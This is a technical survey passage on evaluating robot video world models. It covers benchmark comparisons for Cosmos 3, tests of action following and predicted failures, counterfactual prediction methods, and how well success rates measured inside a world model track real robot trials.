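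The format of the prompts matters more. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on long structured descriptions that list the objects, the camera and the order of events, and it had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the benchmark prompts into that form. WorldPhy gave every model the short original instruction. In the audit of Physics-IQ, clearer, more structured prompts raised Nano's score by 5.8 points and lowered Wan's by 2.6, which cut Wan's lead from 11.5 points to 3.1.

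Rewriting can also shift part of the test to another model. NVIDIA's rewriter has to describe how events unfold, so it must infer likely causes and effects. If it writes that the dominoes stop at the duck, the video generator only has to draw what the text describes. For Physics-IQ, NVIDIA went further and refined the prompts over several rounds. Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point when Claude Opus 4.8 expanded their own prompts for Nano, so ordinary rewriting does not seem to explain NVIDIA's much higher score. NVIDIA also tuned the sampling settings on its automated video benchmarks, which tends to favour its own model.

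Clip length probably hurt Nano on WorldPhy. Nano generated 16-second clips at 480 × 384 pixels, while Wan generated five-second clips at a higher resolution. One error at any point fails the whole clip. If a model avoids a certain error in 90% of five-second stretches, it avoids it in about 0.9^3.2 ≈ 71% of 16-second clips. NVIDIA's R-Bench test used 121 frames, about five seconds at Nano's usual frame rate. Length doesn't fully explain the result, since MiniMax H3 and Kling ranked highest with clips of about 15 seconds. Nano also ran with 35 denoising steps instead of the 50 NVIDIA recommends.

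Finally, the tests measure different things. Visual quality makes up half of the PAI-Bench and R-Bench scores but isn't part of the WorldPhy score. On WorldPhy, Nano trails Wan most in entity consistency (0.64 against 0.91) and geometry (0.68 against 0.93). In one of Nano's videos, a hand puts an apple in a bowl and a second apple appears in the hand. Such a video can still get a decent score on PAI-Bench or R-Bench if its motion is smooth and its frames are attractive.

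Because of these differences, neither the lead NVIDIA reports nor the large deficit WorldPhy reports is reliable as a general verdict. The audit is the fairest comparison in the table because it tested Nano with clear prompts and the same five seconds of video as Wan, and it puts Nano slightly behind. A developer who plans to send Nano short, plain instructions should expect results closer to WorldPhy's. All of these tests give Cosmos 3 the task in words rather than as a sequence of robot actions, so they don't measure how well it predicts the result of a particular push.

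## Does the prediction change correctly when the action changes?

A robot that compares two pushes inside a world model needs the two predictions to differ in the right way. A model can generate video that breaks no physical law and still show a cup sliding equally far after a gentle push and a hard one. People often run together three questions about such a push:

- *What usually follows?* p(outcome | h). In recordings that start like this scene, how often does the cup fall?
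- *What follows if the robot does a′?* p(outcome | h, do(a′)). If the robot now pushes at 2 m/s, how likely is the cup to fall?
- *What would have followed in this same episode under a′?* p(outcome under a′ | h, a, what happened). The robot pushed at 1 m/s and the cup slid 25 cm. Would it have fallen at 2 m/s?

A video generator without action inputs can only predict what usually happens next. Developers build action-conditioned models to predict what follows from a chosen action. These models can do so if the training data cover that action and nothing unrecorded influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome. Asking what would have happened in the same episode under a different action requires a counterfactual prediction, which also depends on what actually happened after the original action. World models don't normally take that as an input.

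### Does the arm follow its commands?

The most direct test of action following measures the robot in the generated video. A program estimates the gripper's position p̂ and rotation matrix R̂ in each frame and compares them with the commanded p and R:

position error = ‖p̂ − p‖

rotation error = arccos( (tr(R̂ᵀR) − 1) / 2 )

If the command moves the gripper 5 cm to the left, but the video shows it moving 4.2 cm left and 0.6 cm forward, the position error is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 cm.

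Another test uses an inverse-dynamics network to estimate the action from successive video frames, and the tester compares this estimate with the command. The network can also be wrong. If it has learned that grippers near cups usually close, for example, it may output a closing action that the video doesn't show. *Cosmos 3* has an inverse-dynamics mode that could be used for this test, but if the same model generated the videos, its estimates may share the errors the test is meant to find.

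Neither test reveals much unless the commands differ from what the scene suggests, because a model that ignores its action input can still get expected movements roughly right. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes a suitable setup for Cosmos 3 Nano on real DROID recordings. The model receives one composite image from a wrist camera and two external cameras, plus 16 gripper movements, and generates the next 16 frames. Each action sequence also has a reversed version, with the sign of every translation and rotation flipped and the gripper's opening unchanged. If the recorded command was 5 cm to the left, a model that ignores the reversal and still shows the recorded movement will be 10 cm off.

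The PSNR gain NVIDIA reports for Cosmos 3 on the AgiBot robot is weak evidence that the model follows actions, because PSNR measures the whole image and the model's recorded actions can already reveal part of the outcome.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EWMBench*, compare the gripper's path in generated videos with its path in real AgiBot recordings. A detector finds the gripper in each frame, and three scores compare the paths, each scaled so that higher is better. The first is based on the Hausdorff distance, which looks for the point on either path that lies furthest from the other path:

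H(A, B) = max( max over a in A of min over b in B of ‖a − b‖, max over b in B of min over a in A of ‖a − b‖ )

One large detour is enough to make the first score poor. The second, based on dynamic time warping, matches the two paths point by point in order while allowing for differences in timing. The third compares speeds and accelerations. Hu and colleagues tested the scores on altered videos. Reversing a sequence clearly lowered only the time-warping score. Repeating frames, which makes a video stutter, lowered the third score but raised the time-warping score.

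Fine-tuning the open video generator LTX on robot data raised its Hausdorff score from 0.16 to 0.48 and its speed score from 0.10 to 0.62. The better of two commercial models, Kling 1.6, scored 0.32 and 0.30. These large differences are weak evidence about action following, because all seven models received their instructions in words. Hu and colleagues knew of no open action-conditioned video model to test. A video also loses points if the robot reaches the cup by a different but perfectly good path. Each model had three attempts at every episode, and only the attempt closest to the recording counted, but a robot planning a new movement has no recording to compare its attempts with.

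The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) still uses the benchmark. On 21 samples from seven tasks, it reports a total of 4.60 for its own language-conditioned model and 4.05 for the runner-up, LVP. LVP scored 0.62 on time warping but only 0.04 on speed and acceleration, so its gripper took roughly the right path at the wrong speed. A prediction with the wrong speed is little help in deciding whether a push will knock over a cup.

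### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

In a predicted video, an arm can follow its commands perfectly while the objects around it respond wrongly. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both the arm's motion and the objects' response in eight simulated environments, with more than 15,000 trajectories in total. Xue, Chen and colleagues trained a separate video model, ACWM-DiT, from scratch for each environment. Each model predicts the rest of the video from one image and the actions. They tested each model under familiar conditions and under conditions that differed in one planned respect.

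Their most useful measure is the mean squared error over only the pixels that change in the true video. A small cup barely affects an average over the whole image, and this measure mostly avoids that problem. The table gives this error multiplied by 1,000.

| Environment | Numbers per action | What changes in the shifted test | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | 2 | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
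| Stack Cube | 7 | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Push Rope | 2 | Rope length | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Cloth Move | 3 | Cloth size | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Push Sand | 7 | Amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pour Water | 4 | Water level | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Robot Arm | 7 | Region the arm reaches | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Reacher | 2 | Region the arm reaches | 5.6 | 8.9 |

The Robot Arm result is the most worrying. The main challenge in this scene is predicting the arm's position, which its joint angles fully determine, so the model doesn't have to infer hidden friction or weight. Yet the error quadruples when the arm moves into parts of the workspace that the training data left out. The model seems to have learned what the arm looks like in familiar positions without learning how joint angles determine position.

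Xue and colleagues conclude that models generalise well on simple tasks with clear geometry and only a few numbers per action. Push Cube and Reacher fit that conclusion. Push Rope also has only two numbers per action, but its error grows fivefold from a very low level, so it fits less well. The error for Push Cube falls in the shifted test, probably because some of the new scenes are easier. Cubes still occasionally vanish, and in Pour Water some of the liquid disappears when the amount is unfamiliar.

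The experiments also compared two ways of adding actions to a video generator. Cross-attention, which passes information from the action tokens to the video tokens, worked better than shifting and scaling the network's signals when each action consisted of many numbers. The two methods worked equally well when there were only a few.

### Commands that should fail

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model can learn from them that a gripper above a cup leads to a cup in the air, whatever the command was. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this *optimism bias*. They describe the model's prediction as a product of two factors:

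p(video | image, action) ∝ p_prior(video | image) · p_residual(video | image, action)

If the first factor strongly favours success, it can drown out an action that should lead to failure.

To test for optimism bias, Yang and colleagues take an action sequence that succeeds, keep the starting image, and alter the actions so that they should fail. They do this in one of six ways: too little grip force, early release, slipping while carrying, shaking at contact, a tilted wrist, or overshooting the object. Optimism bias is the share of these cases in which the model still predicts success. The table shows the share of failures preserved, meaning the cases in which the model correctly predicts failure. Vision-language models judge each video by majority vote over seven frames from late in the video, and Yang and colleagues report more than 85% agreement with human labels.

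| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed (%) | Failures preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 2B, adapted to GR-1 | Motor commands | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo 14B, adapted to GR-1 | Motor commands | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos 2B, adapted to GR-1 | Motor commands | 68 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos 14B, adapted to GR-1 | Motor commands | 54 | 15.4 |
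| Cosmos 14B, adapted to GR-1 | Text | 76 | 30.8 |
| Wan2.1 14B | Text | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan2.2 5B | Text | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse (closed) | Text | 96 | 56.4 |
| WanX (closed) | Text | 70 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (closed) | Text | 100 | 35.9 |

Adapting the small DreamDojo to the GR-1 humanoid made it far better at showing normal tasks but about half as good at showing failures. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to post-training on successful episodes, but they did not test whether adding failed episodes to the training data would fix it. NVIDIA kept failed attempts in Cosmos 3's robot data, but MiraBench covers only earlier Cosmos models, so it doesn't show whether including failures helps.

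All but one of the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model. One case therefore changes a score by about 2.6 points, roughly the difference between the two motor-command Cosmos models, so that difference could be chance. The drop from 48.7 to 23.1 is about ten cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. Comparing the text models with the motor-command models is unfair to the motor-command models, because the text models are given a description of the failure, such as an early release, which is a much clearer hint than a small change in a list of motor commands.

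Oddly, the original DreamDojo 14B completes 18% of normal tasks, yet the benchmark scores it as predicting success in 87% of the cases that should fail. The tests at the two levels may use different tasks, or the judge may check whether a rollout still resembles the model's own prediction for the unaltered action. In the second case, a model that hardly reacts to its commands would count as optimistic even if it rarely shows success. Either way, the model is failing to respond to the action, but the score doesn't cleanly measure how often it predicts success.

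Finally, nobody ran the altered commands on a robot. Yang and colleagues infer from the physics of each task that the attempt would fail. That inference is safe when the gripper opens in mid-air, but less safe when it grips a light cup slightly more weakly.

### What would have happened in the same episode

The tests so far ask what follows from an action. A counterfactual prediction starts from an episode that has already happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a general method for making one, in three steps:

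1. *Abduction*: use what happened to infer the hidden conditions of the episode.
2. *Intervention*: replace the action and leave those conditions as they were.
3. *Prediction*: work out what follows.

Suppose a robot pushes a block, which leaves the gripper at speed v and slides v²/(2μg) before it stops, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient. The robot cannot see μ, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The robot pushes at 1 m/s and the block slides 0.255 m. How far would it have slid at 2 m/s?

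With μ = 0.2 the formula gives 1/(2 · 0.2 · 9.81) = 0.255 m for the push that took place, and with μ = 0.4 it gives 0.127 m. So μ must be 0.2. With the same μ and a speed of 2 m/s, it gives 4/(2 · 0.2 · 9.81) = 1.02 m.

A model that ignores the observed slide still treats both friction values as equally likely, so it gives equal weight to distances of 1.02 m and 0.51 m. Their average is about 0.76 m, which the block would not travel under either friction value. If the table ends 0.9 m away, a model that predicts the average would keep the block on the table, when it would actually fall. A model that samples its predictions would show a fall half the time, which was the correct probability before the first push but not after the observed slide.

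Abduction is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the gripper had slipped and launched the block at 1.41 m/s, a slide of 0.255 m would have implied μ = 0.4.

A world model with a long memory can also use an earlier push to predict a new one without making a counterfactual prediction. If the robot is about to push the same block again, the model can infer the friction from the first push and predict the second. But a retry shares only the lasting conditions of the first attempt, such as friction and weight, while a counterfactual also keeps the accidents of that attempt, such as a slipping finger. *WhatIf*, a proposal for a counterfactual world model, uses separate variables for the physics (P) and the accidents (U). For a retry, it keeps P and draws a new U.

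### Why more recordings cannot settle it

In the block example the formula was known, but a world model has to learn from recordings, each of which shows the result of only one action. *WhatIf* proves with a two-line example that such recordings are not enough. Let U be a standard normal random variable, and let S(a) and S(a′) be the outcomes of two actions in the same episode.

Model 1: S(a) = U and S(a′) = U

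Model 2: S(a) = U and S(a′) = −U

The bell curve is symmetric, so −U has the same distribution as U, and the two models make the same predictions for each action. But if the robot does a and the outcome is 1, Model 1 implies that a′ would also have given 1, while Model 2 implies that it would have given −1.

As a physical example, let S be the distance in centimetres that a pushed cup drifts to the right. Action a is a push with the gripper in its normal position, and a′ is the same push with the gripper rotated 180 degrees. In one warehouse, the tables tilt slightly, each by a different amount, so a cup drifts the same way under both actions. In another, the tables are level but the gripper fingers are slightly bent, so rotating the gripper reverses the drift. If the recordings include only one push for each table and gripper, the two warehouses can produce the same data, and a model then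 cannot learn which warehouse it is in, however much of that data it has.

For the same reason, the random noise that a video generator starts from need not represent the same tilted table when the action changes. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that ordinary training does not justify finding the noise that reproduces an observed video and reusing it with a different action. One can relabel the noise separately for each action, for example by swapping U and −U for a′ only, without changing any prediction that the training data could check.

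A robot that only has to choose the action with the best average result doesn't need counterfactuals. The averages are the same in both warehouses, and good recordings can establish them. But the warehouses differ in whether switching actions would do harm. Suppose the cup falls if it drifts more than 1 cm to the right, which happens to about 16% of cups under either action. With tilted tables, the same cups fall under both actions, so switching from a to a′ never breaks a cup that would have survived. With bent fingers, switching breaks such a cup in 16% of episodes. The averages can't distinguish these two cases, and for the same reason they can't establish whether a robot's choice caused a particular accident.

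So every method for counterfactual prediction has to add an assumption or a source of information that ordinary recordings lack.

### Several futures, one set of physics

We can measure one kind of inconsistency between predictions without knowing which prediction is correct. Suppose a model predicts that the block slides 0.255 m at 1 m/s and 0.51 m at 2 m/s. Each prediction is plausible by itself, but they are inconsistent because the first implies a friction coefficient of μ = 0.2 and the second implies μ = 0.4 for the same block.

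He, Ding and Yang (2026), in *OneWorld*, measure this with the *shared-world gap*. They generate K videos from the same starting image with different actions, and extract the motion of the objects from each. A physics simulator then replays each action with many possible physical settings w. If ℓₖ(w) is the average distance between the motion in video k and the simulated motion with settings w, then

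E_ind = (1/K) · Σₖ min over wₖ of ℓₖ(wₖ)

E_shared = min over w of (1/K) · Σₖ ℓₖ(w)

gap = E_shared − E_ind

E_ind is the error when each video is fitted with its own physics settings, and E_shared is the error when all videos are fitted with the same settings. If we compare only the final distances in the two block predictions, E_ind is 0. The best single value, μ = 0.4, fits the fast push exactly but misses the slow one by 0.127 m. Averaged over the two pushes, E_shared is 0.064 m, and so is the gap between E_shared and E_ind.

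OneWorld tries to reduce the gap by training. A network called the mechanism interpreter looks at each action and its predicted outcome and estimates a probability distribution qₖ(W) over hidden physical conditions W. The method then scores how well the K distributions agree, where π(W) is the distribution before any push:

C = ∫ π(W)^(1−K) · Πₖ qₖ(W) dW

With two equally likely friction values and two pushes, C is 2 if both pushes indicate μ = 0.2 and 0 if they indicate different values. If one push barely moves the block and reveals nothing about friction, C is 1, which counts neither for nor against the model. He et al. train the interpreter on groups of simulated videos that share the same physics and on groups that don't. They then freeze the interpreter and use C as an extra term in the video model's training and as a correction during generation.

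| Environment | Gap, ACWM-DiT | Gap, OneWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | 0.0225 | 0.0036 |
| Push Rope | 0.0139 | 0.0021 |
| Pour Water | 0.0350 | 0.0056 |
| Mean | 0.0238 | 0.0037 |

The mean gap falls by 84.3%, while the error on moving pixels improves by only about 3%. Two models can score almost equally well when each video is tested separately but differ greatly in how consistent their videos are with each other. Starting every video from the same random noise made the gap larger in all three environments (0.0305 in Push Cube), which agrees with the argument against reusing noise.

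A small gap does not prove that the physics is right, since a model that used the same wrong friction for every push would have no gap. OneWorld makes the alternatives consistent with one another, which is useful for planning, but it does not take an observed outcome as input, so it does not tie them to a push that has already happened. The interpreter needs training groups in which several actions start from the same hidden conditions. Such groups are easy to make in a simulator but rare in robot recordings. He and colleagues used two real-robot datasets, BAIR and RoboNet, only to test the underlying video model on single predictions, without the interpreter or the shared-physics training.

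### Adding the observed surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* uses a much simpler rule, which needs no new training. Let μ̂(z, a) be an ordinary model's prediction of the next latent state from state z and action a. (The hat distinguishes it from the friction coefficient.) After the robot has done a and reached the state z_next, the estimate for another action a′ is

z_next + μ̂(z, a′) − μ̂(z, a)

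This estimate adds the predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome. For the block, an ordinary model predicts an average slide of 0.191 m at 1 m/s and 0.764 m at 2 m/s. Adding the difference of 0.573 m to the observed 0.255 m gives 0.83 m. This is closer to the true 1.02 m than the plain average of 0.76 m, but it still wrongly predicts that the block stays on the table, which ends at 0.9 m.

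The rule is exact if the effects of the action and the hidden disturbance add up. Over a whole slide they don't, because low friction lengthens a fast slide more than a slow one. But while the block is moving, its distance is v·t − ½·μ·g·t², in which the push and the friction are separate terms, so the rule is exact for the first quarter of a second. After that, the slower block may have stopped, and the terms no longer add. The paper proves more generally that if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces and everything changes smoothly, the rule's squared error, relative to the spread that the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the time step. Without further information, no other method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

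The experiments use frozen image encoders and simulated tasks with a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target. The simulator can replay each episode with the same disturbance and a different action, which gives the true counterfactual. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true outcomes that the predictions account for. In four environments (a robotic hand, a ball-in-cup task, a reaching arm and a liquid-carrying task), the rule raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor given the true simulator but not the observed outcome reached only about 50%. These figures rely on a readout trained to turn image features into physical positions. The rule reached 73–94% when applied directly to the features. For an underwater vehicle, it needed sixteen times as much training data to reach 90–94%.

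The limits matter a great deal for robots that handle objects. In the Push-T task, the disturbance can determine whether the pusher touches the block. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the rule's R² for the block's velocities was 6%, −16% and −44%, against 20–39% for predictions that ignored the observed outcome. The rule also failed when a fault scaled the command, as a worn motor does. Its R² in feature space was then 6–11%, against 41–42% for the ordinary prediction. It fails on raw pixels too. In a test with a simulated boat, adding and subtracting images left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat, and the squared error was about twice that of a prediction that ignored the outcome. A developer therefore cannot apply the rule directly to the frames of a video world model.

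Most manipulation depends on contact, but for now the method suits free movement, such as an arm reaching with an unknown load, better than pushing cups. In free-movement tests, a planner using the method had to find the action that would have reached a goal in the episode just observed, and it succeeded in 35–69% of cases. A planner with the true simulator but without the observed outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

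### Replaying a drive

Developers of driving models have used the word "counterfactual" more freely than most. The paper on the open driving model Vista, for example, claims a "counterfactual reasoning ability". *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) objects that such models receive only the history and the new action. If a car came out of a side street after the history ended, nothing in the model's input indicates that the car should appear.

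They built 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA. Each has three runs: the drive that took place, the same events with the camera car accelerating or braking instead (P), and that altered drive without the event (U). The model sees 1.5 seconds of history and predicts one second. If s measures how similar two videos are, and Δ(x) = s(x, P) − s(x, U), the score is

recovered fraction = (Δ(prediction) − Δ(U)) / (Δ(P) − Δ(U))

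A score of 0 means the prediction looks like the run without the event, and 1 means it matches the true counterfactual. Vista scored 0.38 and another open model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31, so both models' predictions were closer to the run without the event.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues then gave the models the missing evidence. Their program estimates the depth of every pixel in the recorded drive, computes what the camera would have seen from its new position, and has the unchanged world model fill in the parts the recording didn't show. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67. Moving the recorded pixels and filling the holes with the ordinary prediction was enough to reach 0.68 and 0.67, so moving the pixels accounts for nearly all of the gain. After that step, the world model mainly made the picture cleaner.

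The method assumes that the other vehicles would have moved exactly the same way even if the action had been different. That is reasonable for one second, before another driver could react, and CARLA's scripted traffic guarantees it. The assumption does not hold for a robot arm pushing a cup, because a different push changes where the cup goes. Recorded pixels could still be used for the table and everything else that the arm doesn't affect.

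### Learning from the road not taken

Counterfactual predictions could also help train policies. In reinforcement learning, a program makes an action more likely if the action's result was better than some comparison. When the comparison comes from separate rollouts, luck can hide the effect of the action. For example, the table may have been slippery in one rollout and rough in the other. Comparing both actions under the same hidden conditions removes much of that noise. *WhatIf* shows that if two actions' results have equal variance and a correlation ρ across conditions, pairing them multiplies the number of rollouts needed by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, one tenth as many rollouts are enough.

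*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. It gets counterfactuals either by training a model on pairs of outcomes that share the same randomness, or by finding the noise behind an observed outcome in a diffusion model and reusing it with another action. Recordings cannot justify reusing the noise, but the problem is less serious here. Kim and colleagues prove that any causal model consistent with the environment's probabilities gives the right policy update on average, even if its individual counterfactuals are false. A poor choice of causal model only makes the updates noisier. The proof requires exact counterfactuals for the chosen causal model and randomness that doesn't depend on the policy. Errors in a learned model still introduce some bias.

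They tested the noise-reuse version on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. This counterfactual model preserved the observed obstacles much better than an ordinary world model (pixel error of 2.3 against 9.6). Policies trained with it hit 3.8% of obstacles, against 7.9% with the ordinary model. Over 15 training runs, the spread in hit rates was about 1 percentage point with the counterfactual model and 14 with the ordinary one, so the difference in averages may come from a few very bad runs. The game is also a favourable case, because the obstacles appear regardless of what the dinosaur does.

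*WhatIf* is the proposal aimed most directly at manipulation. It infers hidden physics and noise from an observed episode, and for each alternative action it builds a new graph of which objects affect which. If a robot pushed a red block into a blue one, the graph links the gripper to the red block and the red block to the blue one. For a grasp instead of a push, the model keeps the inferred weights and friction but may drop the link between the blocks and so predict no collision. Any object that neither action affects has exactly the same outcome as in the recording. This approach is meant to handle the contacts for which the simple addition rule fails. It assumes that the history contains everything that influenced the choice of action, that the data cover the alternatives, and that the graph captures the real mechanism. The paper describes planned simulator experiments but reports no results,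 so it is unknown whether a network can learn such graphs well enough.

### Real robots and simulators

Almost all the evidence from real robots concerns what happens after a given action. Evidence about how the same episode would have gone under a different action comes from simulators and games, because a real tabletop scene cannot be reset to exactly the same state and rerun with the same chance events.

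| Work | Source of the test data | What the prediction is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Real AgiBot robots | Recorded gripper path |
| Yang and colleagues | Robot recordings with altered commands | Failure inferred from the task |
| Xue and colleagues | Simulated objects and arms | Simulated video |
| He and colleagues | Three simulated environments | Best fit with one set of physics |
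| *Counterfactual World Models* | Simulated robots and vehicles | Replay with the same disturbance |
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | CARLA driving simulator | Replay with the same traffic |
| Kim and colleagues | Bandit problems and a browser game | Known randomness, or the observed obstacles |

A laboratory could partly test this with a real robot by pushing a block, putting it back and pushing it again at a different speed. The friction and weight would be the same in both pushes, but a momentary slip of the gripper would not carry over. Simulated results in *Counterfactual World Models* suggest that this difference between lasting and momentary conditions matters. Carrying the observed error forward raised planning success over three steps from 4–25% to 11–51% when one fault lasted through a whole episode, but changed it by between −4 and 6 points when the disturbance changed at every step.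 Repeated pushes would therefore be a fair test of whether a world model learns a block's friction from watching it slide, and they would require only robot time.

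## Can tests inside a world model stand in for tests on a real robot?

Testing a robot policy properly takes hundreds of trials, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. Tests inside a world model need no manual resets, can't damage the robot or its surroundings, and can run in parallel. Developers would like to use them to decide which version of a policy to keep, or whether a robot is ready for customers. Several groups report that success rates inside a world model correlate almost perfectly with real ones. But a model can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how often, how and under what conditions they fail, so its usefulness depends on the decision.

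### How the test works

A closed-loop test has five steps:

1. The developer takes a camera image from the start of a real trial.
2. The policy receives the image and the instruction, and chooses an action.
3. The world model generates the image that should follow from that action.
4. The policy receives the generated image and chooses again, until time runs out.
5. A judge decides from the video whether the robot completed the task. The judge can be a person, a vision-language model or a small trained classifier.

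The developer then compares the results with real trials of the same policies. *RoboWorld* did this for eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that collects real trials on the DROID setup. Each generated trial lasts 30 seconds and starts from the first images of a real trial, taken by two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The 4,186 generated trials took about 100 hours on an H100 GPU, or roughly 86 seconds each.

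This speed comes from a model that needs only four denoising steps. It generates 15.3 frames per second, compared with 5.7 for Ctrl-World at the same number of steps. When a model trains on a history it generated itself, the recorded next frame may no longer fit that history. The training method, Step Forcing, addresses this by having the network apply only one denoising step to the past frames, so the history contains small errors but stays close to the recording. In a fraction of cases, the network skips that step.

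The judge also affects the result. If a cup vanishes from the gripper halfway through a video, a judge limited to "success" or "failure" counts the world model's mistake as a failure of the policy. *RoboWorld* therefore uses GPT-4o to score from 0 to 5, with credit for whatever the policy achieved before the video went wrong. This score is a fairer measure of the policy, but it is no longer a success rate.

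Other studies replay actions instead. They run the policy in the real world or a physics simulator, record its actions, and give the whole sequence to the world model, which only has to predict the outcome. Replay is easier for the model because its visual errors cannot affect the policy's actions. The recorded actions can also reveal part of the outcome, as in Cosmos 3's training data. For example, if the gripper goes back for a second attempt, the first probably failed.

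Replay is a good way to find out whether a world model predicts outcomes correctly. It cannot replace a real test of a policy that reacts to what it sees, because the developer needs the real test to get the actions. (The exception is a policy that plans its whole movement from one image, since its actions exist before the robot moves.)

### What the scores measure

Let sᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, ŝᵢ its success rate in the world model, and K the number of policies. *Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line:

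r = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(ŝᵢ − m) / √( Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − m)² )

Here s̄ and m are the averages of the real and predicted rates. *Spearman's rank correlation* ρ applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the order is right. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) takes into account how much a wrong order matters:

MMRV = (1/K) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| · [1 if the model orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

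If a model swaps two policies whose real success rates are 60% and 80%, and orders two others correctly, MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1. Swapping policies with rates of 60% and 61% would give only 0.005. The last two scores compare the rates themselves:

mean absolute error = (1/K) · Σᵢ |ŝᵢ − sᵢ|

bias = (1/K) · Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

A positive bias means that the world model makes policies look better than they are. The correlations and MMRV can all be perfect while the model is badly biased, as in this invented example:

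| Policy | Real success | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 80% |

The points lie exactly on a line, so r = 1, ρ = 1 and MMRV = 0, but the mean error is (30 + 20 + 10 + 0)/4 = 15 points. If a company releases any policy that succeeds at least 60% of the time, policy B passes in the world model even though on the robot it fails more often than it succeeds.

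A developer with real results for A and D could work out the line, real = 2 × predicted − 80, and use it to correct the predictions for the other two. This works only if the policy being corrected lies on the same line, and it doubles any random error in the predicted rate.

### The favourable results

*RoboWorld* reports correlations of r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970 with the real RoboArena leaderboard. The correlation rose with the number of trials, as expected if errors in individual videos average out over more scenes and tasks. Because the scores run from 0 to 5, these correlations are evidence about ranking but provide little evidence about absolute success.

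*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares success rates in a world model with those in real trials. The researchers built the model, HF-WM, by training Cosmos 3 Nano further on recordings of robots and human hands. For six RoboArena policies, they gave HF-WM the first image and the recorded actions from the same 90 real trials per policy, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. The correlation was 0.983, MMRV was 0.002 and the mean error was 2.4 points. This is an excellent result for replaying recorded actions, but it doesn't show what would happen if the policies had to react to HF-WM's own images.

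*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also ran a closed-loop test, but compared the results with a physics simulator, LIBERO, instead of a real robot. It tested eight versions of the policy OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29% to 85%, and started each from the same 300 states. An image classifier decided whether each generated frame showed a completed task. PrimeSim ranked all eight versions in the same order as LIBERO. Its success rates correlated with LIBERO's at r = 0.99 and differed from them by 2.8 percentage points on average and by no more than 7.

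A world model's estimates can correlate strongly with actual success rates and still misrank the best policies, which are the ones a developer would most want to tell apart. The comparison model in that study, a version of Wan2.2 trained on the same LIBERO tasks, reached r = 0.91. But it underestimated the three best policies, whose actual success rates in the simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its estimates were therefore about 67%, 69% and 67%, which put the best policy last of the three by a fraction of a point.

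*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, measures how much the result depends on preparing the model for the task. It uses RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference. The developers took five checkpoints (versions saved at different points in one training run) and replayed each one's actions from 200 starting states.

| Task-specific training trials | r | MMRV | Mean error (points) |
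|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 | 0.162 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.074 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 0.976 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 0.989 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0 | 2.4 |

The ranking is already perfect at 200 training trials, and the estimated success rates keep improving with more. However, the training trials came in equal numbers from the same five checkpoints that were tested. With 1,000 training trials, each checkpoint had already run 200 times in the simulator, as often as in the test. Counting the successes in those runs would have given each rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Adapting the model is useful if it also works for later checkpoints, which this experiment did not test.

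*Pelican-Sim 1.0* also separately checks its judge, a small vision-language model trained for these tasks. The judge was right about 92.6% of simulator videos and 91.4% of generated ones. Even a perfect world model would give distorted results with such a judge. If the judge mislabels 9% of successes and 9% of failures, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed about 25% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed about 75%.

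| Work | Policies | Trials per policy | Procedure | Compared with | r | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | about 520 | Closed loop | Real robots | 0.989 | – |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 90 | Replay | Real robots | 0.983 | 2.4 |
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | 300 | Closed loop | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| *Pelican-Sim 1.0* | 5 | 200 | Replay | RoboTwin simulator | 0.994 | 2.4 |

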